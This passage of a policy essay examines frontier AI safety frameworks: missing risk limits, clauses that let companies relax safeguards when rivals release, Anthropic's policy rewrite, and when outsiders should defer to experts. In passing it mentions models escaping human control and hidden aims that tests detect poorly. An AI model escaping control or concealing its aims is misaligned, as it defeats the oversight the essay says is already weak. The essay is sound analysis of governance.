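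The AI developers' safety frameworks contain no such figure. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined versions from 2023 to 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They found that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating it. All three are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.

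Collman and colleagues object that the frameworks list particular dangers but never estimate the total risk. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand that capability well enough. They reply that this is no reason to treat the risk as zero, and that a responsible company would need grounds for putting it below some stated percentage. They also object that the frameworks equate a model's abilities with its test results, though a model may have a dangerous ability that the tests failed to bring out.

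Anyone can check whether a document contains a limit, including the many people who disagree with Collman and colleagues that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster. The versions Collman and colleagues examined are now old, and Anthropic, for one, has since rewritten its policy. In *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026), Singhal still found that the leading frameworks measured safeguards against standards the developers had set themselves, not against a level of risk that reflects what society wants. In its framework, Meta promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta itself judges what is acceptable. Singhal contrasts this with the international standard that defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where society's values determine what is tolerable.

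Khlaaf and Myers West reach a similar conclusion, though they consider talk of existential risk from AI speculative and worry mainly about unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure. They argue that AI companies have used the supposed race with China to justify setting their own tolerance for risk, whereas elected representatives and regulators set it for nuclear power and other technologies. This overstates how democratic the earlier process was. Engineers derived aviation's one-in-a-billion figure from accident statistics, and nobody voted on it, but a public regulator adopted it and manufacturers had to meet it.

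When a company doesn't put a number on a risk, it is hard for outsiders to compare its standards with their own. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", which a reader might take to mean one in 1,000 or one in a million. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be eight million at one in 1,000 and 8,000 at one in a million.

Developers have some reason to avoid putting a number on the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but AI developers have no such rates for a model's intentions. Hassabis objects that giving a chance of doom implies more precision than anyone has, and this applies equally to a number in a framework. Amodei's objection to comparing the risk to rolling dice is also relevant, because the risk depends on precautions that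 a company hasn't chosen yet. Developers can much more easily test whether a model can help somebody make a known weapon, and the frameworks are built around thresholds of that kind.

Collman and colleagues answer that sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and that the company can revise it as it learns more. They note that NASA publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. The purpose of publishing a figure is largely to let outsiders say if they think it is wrong. Amodei's point about precautions is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a company could state the risk it expects with its planned safeguards in place. Setting a limit is easier than estimating the risk, since a company can say what risk it would refuse to take before it knows how to measure the risk it is taking.

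When a risk is stated as a number, other people can judge whether it is too high, which they can't do when it is only called "low". Adrian Kent could show that the physicists at Brookhaven were comfortable with far too much risk only because they had written down how much risk they meant. Numbers can still mislead. Arthur Compton seems to have invented his three-in-a-million limit for igniting the atmosphere, and aviation's one-in-a-billion standard didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing had missed the failure that caused them.

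Amodei now wants the government to be able to block releases, and even internal training, that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this and expects officials to make many disputed judgement calls, but thinks this would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest. Under such a law, someone other than the developer would have to decide what "unacceptable" means.

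## Do AI companies treat a rival's release as a reason to relax?

A company that puts no number on the total risk it accepts can still argue that its own model adds very little. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, while absolute risk is the total. A company can choose among several baselines, including a world without AI, the models available in some past year, its own previous model, or a competitor's. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, partly because the absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is so hard to estimate. They wrote their brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London.

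The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a difficult step in making a weapon using only the internet, 25% can do it with a rival's model, and 27% can do it with a company's new model. The new model adds 22 percentage points over the internet alone, but two over the rival's model.

The companies' policies contain the claim that their own release adds little risk when a rival has already released something similar. This is different from concluding that a model must be safe because a rival released it, which would be a case of the inference. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, releasing another one like it may add very little risk, even though both are dangerous.

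When a company announces that its model doesn't meaningfully increase risk, outsiders can easily take this to mean that the risk is low. They can also mistake two companies' releases for two independent checks. In the earlier example, a release by the developer under pressure lowered an outsider's estimated chance of danger from 20% to about 17%. If the careful developer then releases a similar model, an outsider who treats the two decisions as independent will lower the estimate to about 4%. But if the careful developer releases whenever the other one has, its decision adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at about 17%.

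### What the policies allow

Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with "High or Critical" capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

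The promise to announce the change is valuable because outsiders would learn that OpenAI considers a rival's model dangerous and poorly protected. They should then worry more about both models. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weaker limit. If the rival's filters stopped 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own rate fall from 95% to 51% and still keep this promise, though nearly ten times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

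In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might adopt its own protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept the option of adjusting its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The argument for relaxing is strongest here, because a thief has little reason to steal a model from Google when an equally capable one is easier to get elsewhere.

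Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, defined danger partly by comparison with other models. A model reached the critical level only if some catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, two equally dangerous models from different companies would both fall below that level, because an attacker who lacked one could use the other. The framework also applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, so it might not cover a model that only matched a rival's.

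Meta has since fixed much of this. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, which took effect in April 2026, the main test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and several models can do that at once. Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', but mainly to anticipate risks and choose tests. The framework has no explicit clause that lets Meta weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Although the new version is stricter about what counts as dangerous, it loosens Meta's response to a critical risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

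Rivals' models can still affect Meta's test results. Meta's uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, compared with a control group that has existing resources, including existing AI models. In the weapon-making example above, the measured uplift could therefore be two points instead of 22. But when Meta decides which catastrophes the framework should cover, its baseline is a world without general-purpose AI.

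Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of 13 organisations with published frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. The other three were Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Referring to competitors' risk in this way is unusual outside AI. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they do so to require that a new system be at least as safe. An airline probably couldn't persuade a regulator to relax its standards by pointing to a competitor's worse safety record.

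### What a company would have to know

The companies have a serious argument. Once people can get dangerous help from one model, strict filters on a similar one may do little except annoy legitimate users, and its developer could put that effort to better use. A company that keeps strict filters when its rivals don't may also fall behind and lose its influence over the industry.

But before a company can rely on this argument, it has to know that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks don't explain how companies would determine any of this.

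Developers struggle to answer the first question even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely on published claims, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or come from tests that aren't comparable.

Safeguards are harder to assess from outside, because a rival may keep some of them secret and others may not be visible in how the model behaves. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. If a company has an 80% chance of answering each of the three questions correctly, given that it answered the earlier ones correctly, it has about a 51% chance of answering all three correctly. Competitive pressure also pushes its mistakes towards the answers that let it relax.

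Whether releasing a second dangerous model adds harm depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it adds none only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist might have heard only of the more famous model, or might use one model for the part of a plan that the other does badly. Accidents, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that worsens someone's mental illness, depend more on how many people use poorly protected models, so a second such model will probably add harm.

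The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each poorly protected model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2% with two models and about 4.9% with five. The fifth company to release one therefore adds almost as much risk as the first. Several escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

### How standards can fall

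Standards could fall suddenly if each company is free to relax its safeguards when a rival does. The least careful developer would set the baseline for everyone, and one company weakening its safeguards could lead several others to do the same at about the same time.

They could also fall gradually, through decisions that each look reasonable. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each considers it acceptable to add 10% to the risk that existed just before its release.

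| Release | Increase over the previous baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% |

No company has broken its own rule, but after five releases the total risk is 61% higher than at the start (1.1^5 = 1.61). After eight, it would have more than doubled. If everyone had to stay within 10% of the original baseline, the second release would have failed. A fixed baseline therefore prevents this drift only if companies can't keep updating it.

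A company may be right that its own conduct makes no difference. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death. AI companies that weaken their safeguards one after another could be in a similar position.

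### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, also lets developers rely on an earlier model, but on very different terms. A signatory can skip the usual independent outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model for a particular risk.

The reference model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment, with the AI Office having received the report, or have been on the market before the code's safety chapter came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, and have no known differences or new routes to harm that would make it riskier.

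Developers already know enough about their own models to use them as reference models, but they rarely know enough about a rival's closed model, so most reference models will probably be their own. Williams and colleagues thought the EU's rules left it unclear whether companies could compare their models' safety risks with those of competitors' models. However, the code seems to allow comparisons with openly available models when companies are deciding how well to protect a model from theft.

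The EU code lets a developer do less because an earlier model is supposed to be safe, whereas OpenAI's clause lets the company do less because a rival's model is dangerous. The European approach has a weakness too, because it accepts some older models that never went through the assessment, as the FDA did with medical devices. Negligible differences could also add up if developers use each approved model as the reference for the next.

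### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

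The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company broadened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

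On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the language that implied a pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone can't produce the result that all of them might want. It argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the more careful ones could no longer do the research needed to make it safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

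In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy used to start with strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if rivals didn't have similar ones. The new version starts with more modest safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The rewrite did not weaken any safeguards already in place, but some planned ones, such as protection against theft by the most capable governments, are now only recommendations for the industry. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because the modest safeguards now apply where the old policy would have kept the stronger ones.

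Anthropic makes three promises about competitors in Appendix A of the policy. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if it must to do so. Under the third promise, it will make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a competitor has introduced, if the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay.

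One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. When several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is common, neither promise to delay applies.

It is also unclear whether any model counts as "highly capable" yet. Anthropic found in November that it had met the relevant threshold, but it did not base this finding on current models. Zinner points out that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

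### The case for and against the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, says it was more than a concession to competition. He argues that some of the old requirements could not be met in the time available, and that protecting a model from the best-funded state hackers might have meant pausing for years. The old policy also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because staff knew that admitting a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly pause. Karnofsky thinks a company improves more when its goals are ambitious but achievable.

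Karnofsky also doubts that a lone pause would persuade anyone. There may be a long period when a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. If it paused then, it might just look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He doesn't rule out a lone pause in some circumstances, but he thinks nobody can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to promise one.

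Anthropic's conduct since then gives his argument about risk assessments some support. The company might have found it harder to admit in November that it had met the threshold if this had automatically stopped its work. (METR's criticism and the need to inform investors may have mattered at least as much.)

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would alarm the public and governments much more than a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead. They also note that Anthropic let people believe the old commitment was firmer than it was, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency.

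Williams and Freund add that if regulation is the only solution to the collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. They also think the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. If the company had left the old promise in place and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. I mostly agree, though an honest policy helps outsiders only if they notice that the promise is gone.

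The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to pass off a low marginal risk as a low absolute one. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. These rules would give outsiders much of what they need to tell the two claims apart, although Anthropic decides when the rules apply and can redact the published version.

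So far, Anthropic has not treated its rivals' releases as a sufficient reason to relax. It paused releases in November, though Appendix A probably didn't require it to, since Anthropic had close competitors and little evidence that all of them were careful. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, according to its log of changes to the policy. But it hasn't promised to pause again if a less careful rival goes ahead.

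## When is it reasonable to defer?

Most people cannot test an AI model for dangerous abilities, and even specialists can check only a few of the things they depend on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophical defense of relying on experts, opens with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine investigating any one of these beliefs but not all of them, because there is too much to learn in one lifetime.

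Scientists also rely on work they can't check themselves. Hardwig describes a physics experiment from the early 1980s whose report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent about 60 more analysing a third of it. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig also quotes two philosophers who point out that a layperson who borrowed a laboratory and got a result that contradicted the textbooks could rightly assume they had made a mistake. He concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

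This is a good argument for trusting specialists, but it gives less support than it seems to for judging a risk acceptable because a company went ahead. In Hardwig's account, the outsider needs good reasons to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry. When people rely on one another in a chain, somebody at the end of it must have the evidence. A person who sees a release and concludes that someone must have checked assumes that both conditions are met. The residents of Grenfell Tower had a long chain of experts to rely on, but nobody at the end of it had established that the panels were safe.

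Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they suspect that an expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is unwilling to admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument for themselves.

### Choosing whom to trust

An outsider can learn a lot about an expert without knowing the subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines someone in a parked car with their eyes closed while a person nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener can reasonably believe the description until they open their eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

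Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and reputation among other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records. Novices usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but they can notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. In the dispute over the Brookhaven collider, people who knew no physics could see that the safety reviewers had removed their reassuring phrases after Adrian Kent objected. Such signs are fallible, because a skilled debater can sound well informed without being right.

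Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Companies may choose to fund analyses of their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reader who knew only that a company-funded analysis was favorable would learn very little, since nearly all of them were.

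Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something other people don't.

Nobody can build up a track record on human extinction, so the nearest substitute is the same people's record on smaller predictions. Anthropic, for example, revised its February rating of one risk after finding that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors. The head of Britain's AI Security Institute admitted that he had expected its hardest hacking test to last much longer. Both admissions are to their credit, but they are also evidence that capable people in this field misjudge how well their checks will work.

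### When does a second expert add anything?

Suppose an expert approves 90% of safe products and 30% of dangerous ones, so that her approval has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of safety. A second expert who always repeats her verdict adds no evidence. The same is true of one who agrees with 80% of her approvals whether they are right or wrong, because his agreement multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.8, or 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If the second expert agreed with 80% of her correct approvals but only 40% of her mistaken ones, the two approvals together would have a ratio of 6.

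In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle that a fully dependent opinion never adds weight. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster. The people who repeat her forecasts may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If they follow her because they know her record, their agreement is evidence that she is reliable, and therefore that tomorrow's forecast is right.

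The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that sensible people who rely on someone else normally check either the answer or the person, so their agreement is some evidence. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts much of this but says the weight of the agreement depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it. In his example, Chad copies Beth's exam answers. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and Beth gets five out of six right. If Chad copies blindly, an answer they share is 83% likely to be right, the same as if Beth had given it alone. If he would catch half of her mistakes and never change a correct answer, it is 91% likely to be right. If he were as good as Beth and worked independently, it would be 96%.

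Barnett argues that people's judgments can be completely dependent on each other even if the people have never met. He imagines millions of people who use the same method to tell a chicken's sex. The method is right 90% of the time, and they never misapply it. If they all say that a particular chicken is male, the chance that they are right is still only 90%, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted the rest. AI developers who run similar tests on similar models are partly in this position, even if they ignore each other's results.

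Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that ten identical experts who each make up their own mind are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. In his view, independence is valuable because people with different skills and knowledge can catch different errors. Experts may talk to each other and even change each other's minds, provided they assess the arguments and don't just go along with the conclusion.

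Coady's objection is right about reputations, and it helps explain what foreign regulators' acceptance of the 737 MAX was evidence of. The regulators had good reasons to respect the Federal Aviation Administration, so their trust was evidence that the agency usually did its job well. But it was very little evidence that anyone had examined MCAS, the software that caused the crashes.

### Should outsiders ever think they know better?

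Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) takes deference much further than Hardwig does. Lewis argues that people should nearly always believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, and give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone equally able. Suppose that Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. A bystander who knew only this should settle on 60%. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should too, because neither has any reason to think they are the better judge. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because the leaves still looked like oak leaves to him, he would be counting his own evidence twice.

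Lewis compares an amateur's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, checking the sundial adds nothing. He asks people who dismiss experts as biased, "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but so do amateurs, and economists know more economics. He grants that the drug industry's incentives are imperfect, but thinks it may still do better than an intelligent layperson who has read a lot.

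Part of his case is statistical. If people's errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical error of the average of *n* guesses is one person's typical error divided by √*n*, so averaging 100 guesses cuts the error to a tenth. The gain is smaller when people share errors. If *σ* is one person's typical error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). Even with a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 experts' guesses only cuts the error by about half, as averaging four independent guesses would.

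Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the opposing case the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, sets out to generalize the idea of an efficient market. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. Other systems lack this mechanism. For example, schools might be able to teach far more in the same time, but someone who sees how may be unable to profit from it or make it happen. A reader's summary, *notes on inadequate equilibria* (2017), lists the causes of such failures, including decision-makers who gain nothing from deciding well, people who can't tell good products from bad, and groups that can't coordinate on something better.

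Yudkowsky's main example was the Bank of Japan. He thought its monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars, and that an amateur could see this because the bank's officials had little to gain from changing course and would be blamed if a change went wrong. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the bank never adopted the policy Yudkowsky favored. If so, nobody knows whether he was right. That would be embarrassing in a book about when to trust your own judgement over the experts', although one bad example doesn't refute the general argument about incentives.

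Yudkowsky also warned readers against overusing his argument. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he wrote that a sloppy person could dismiss even physicists' views on the Higgs boson as the product of a broken academic system. Such a person "will detect inadequacy every time", whether or not it exists.

Lewis has the stronger argument on technical questions. An outsider who has read a few articles about neural networks shouldn't overrule people who build them. But his comparison with a clock assumes that the clock's reading depends on the time. If a company would have released a model whatever its tests showed, the release doesn't depend on the danger, however expert the staff are. Yudkowsky's question about who gains from fixing a mistake is therefore more useful for judging what institutions do, though the answer can show only that an error, if there is one, might persist.

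Lewis's own rule is to find the people best placed to answer a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. AI researchers disagree widely about catastrophe, and many of those who answered the 2024 survey gave it at least a 10% chance. Someone who followed the rule would not be confident either that AI is safe or that it will kill everyone.

### Expertise needs feedback

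The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders who made good decisions quickly. They started with opposing views of experts, but in a joint 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

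Fire commanders and experienced nurses can meet these conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts generally can't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, and that someone can be highly skilled at one part of a job and no good at another.

An AI engineer gets fast feedback on whether a program runs or a model scores better on a test. Nobody has had feedback on whether a model will cause a global catastrophe, so skill at building models is weak evidence of skill at judging that risk. This also applies to researchers who predict disaster. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. People can sometimes get reliable answers about unprecedented events by explicit reasoning, as the physicists who reviewed CERN's collider seem to have done.

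### Six questions to ask

The four premises and the need for independence suggest five tests of whether to rely on an institution's decision. A sixth is whether the people who would bear the consequences of a mistake act as if the risk is small. Outsiders can look for the answers in public documents.

1. Attention: does a published document name this particular risk and describe how somebody checked for it?
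2. Competence: is there a record, or an argument open to critics, that shows this kind of check finds the danger when it is there?
3. Responsiveness: has the institution stopped or changed course at real cost after a bad result, or can somebody else make it stop?
4. Shared standard: has anyone who answers to the people at risk set a limit on how much risk is acceptable?
5. Independence: has someone who doesn't need the institution's money, data or permission reached the same conclusion by a different method?
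6. Cost of errors: do those who would have to pay for a mistake take on the risk willingly and cheaply?

Insurers can help answer the last question, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three of them, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude claims arising from AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. But since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that underperform.

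The exclusions are better evidence that insurers find AI losses hard to price, or fear many claims at once, than that they think any one customer faces a high risk. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will almost always face between 70 and 130 claims, and can set its prices accordingly. If all the customers use the same model, and any failure affects all of them at once, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, which would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million either way, but the second kind of risk could bankrupt the insurer.

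Insurers' decisions about coverage are no evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer could cover that risk for a dollar, or refuse to cover it, without having thought about how likely it is.

### Four cases

| Test | Boarding an airliner | Large Hadron Collider | Ordinary faults in a released AI model | Catastrophe from a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
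| Attention | Yes | Yes | Mostly | For some dangers |
| Competence | Yes, over millions of flights | Yes, by public argument | Yes, for common faults | Unproven, especially for misalignment |
| Responsiveness | Yes, but late for the 737 MAX | Never tested | Often | Sometimes |
| Shared standard | Set by public regulators | No agreed limit | Users can often decide for themselves | Set by the developer |
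| Independence | Partial | Partial | Yes, through many users | Little |
| Cost of errors | Insurers cover crashes | No evidence | Mixed | No evidence |
| Verdict | Defer | Defer | Defer for everyday uses | Don't rely on the release |

Airline passengers should defer, mainly because of the safety record. Airliners make millions of flights for every fatal crash, and a crash is impossible to overlook. The case is weaker for a new design, as the 737 MAX shows, so a nervous passenger could reasonably prefer a type of plane that has been flying for years. But even passengers who never check the type are relying on a system shaped by experience from a very large number of flights.

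Outsiders should defer on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, even though most of them can't follow the physics and CERN commissioned the safety review and mostly wrote it. The responsiveness test can't be applied, because the review found nothing that called for a halt. But the argument was public, and any physicist who found a serious hole in it would have become famous, which answers Yudkowsky's question about who gains from correcting a mistake. The published argument deserves trust because it survived criticism, and CERN's decision to switch on the machine adds very little to that.

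It makes sense to rely on other people's experience when judging ordinary faults in a released AI model, such as invented facts, broken code and misread instructions. Users can often see these faults quickly, and developers lose customers if they don't fix them. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses and people use the model a million times a day, it will turn up about 100 times on the first day. An office that tries the model 100 times before buying it has only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. A model that has been popular for months is probably good enough for drafting emails.

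The same reasoning fails for faults that users don't notice, such as plausible but wrong medical advice, and for faults that appear only in one organisation's setup. A hospital that connects a model to its own patient records can't assume that a million office workers have tested that combination. It should run its own trial before relying on the model.

A developer's decision to release a frontier AI model is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept and outside evaluators need their permission to work. Developers do test for some of the dangers, and have sometimes delayed models because of what they found. Deference is more reasonable where the tests are better. A developer's judgement that its model can't help a novice make a known weapon deserves more trust than its judgement that the model has no hidden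 aims, because the tests for hidden aims are worse.

The competence test is the hardest to pass. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI. It says that emerging safety practices often don't fit established methods of risk management and may even undermine them. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. An outsider who defers to specialists about frontier AI should therefore defer to them about this too, and accept that nobody yet has a proven way to show that the risk is low.

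A developer could make deference more reasonable without solving every technical problem. If it published a limit on the total risk it would accept, let outside evaluators work without needing its permission, and answered their findings in public, outsiders could infer much more from its decision to go ahead, though some uncertainty about competence would remain.

### What to do instead of deferring

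One objection is that people who don't defer have only their own judgement, which is probably worse than the company's. A layperson who stops trusting AI companies and trusts a frightening video instead is no better off. Hardwig and Lewis both give good reasons to take the objection seriously.

An outsider can give a release little weight without claiming to know more about AI than the company does, because the release would look much the same whether or not the model was dangerous. They can still defer to specialists, especially those with no stake in the product, and to people who have read the system cards and can explain what the tests were able to find. If a company's own experts say a risk is small and give their reasons, their statement deserves more weight than the release, but less than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain.

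When experts disagree and there is no good way to rank them, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief if they can. In a decision about risk, suspending belief can't mean treating the risk as zero. Suppose three equally credible groups put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 10% and 30%. The average is about 14%. If someone were fully persuaded that the middle group should also have said 1%, their average would still be about 11%. As long as one credible group is seriously worried, reassurance from another can lower the average only by a limited amount.

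It also helps to keep two estimates separate, as people do in a forum discussion of *in defence of epistemic modesty*. One is based only on the arguments you have seen, and the other also takes other people's views into account. A reader might find the arguments for catastrophe unconvincing and still give it a 5% chance, because many people who know more are worried. Sharing both estimates prevents a group from mistaking borrowed opinions for independent ones.

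How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants a model's help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a view on human extinction, and refusing to use the model would barely affect that risk. A legislator or a large customer has more influence and can put the six questions to the company directly. If the company can't say how it checked for a danger, what result would have made it stop, or who outside the company has seen the evidence, the legislator can require those answers by law and the customer can make them a condition of the contract. Waiting for the answers may delay useful products, but that delay is easier to justify for a danger that could kill millions than for a fault that a software update can fix.
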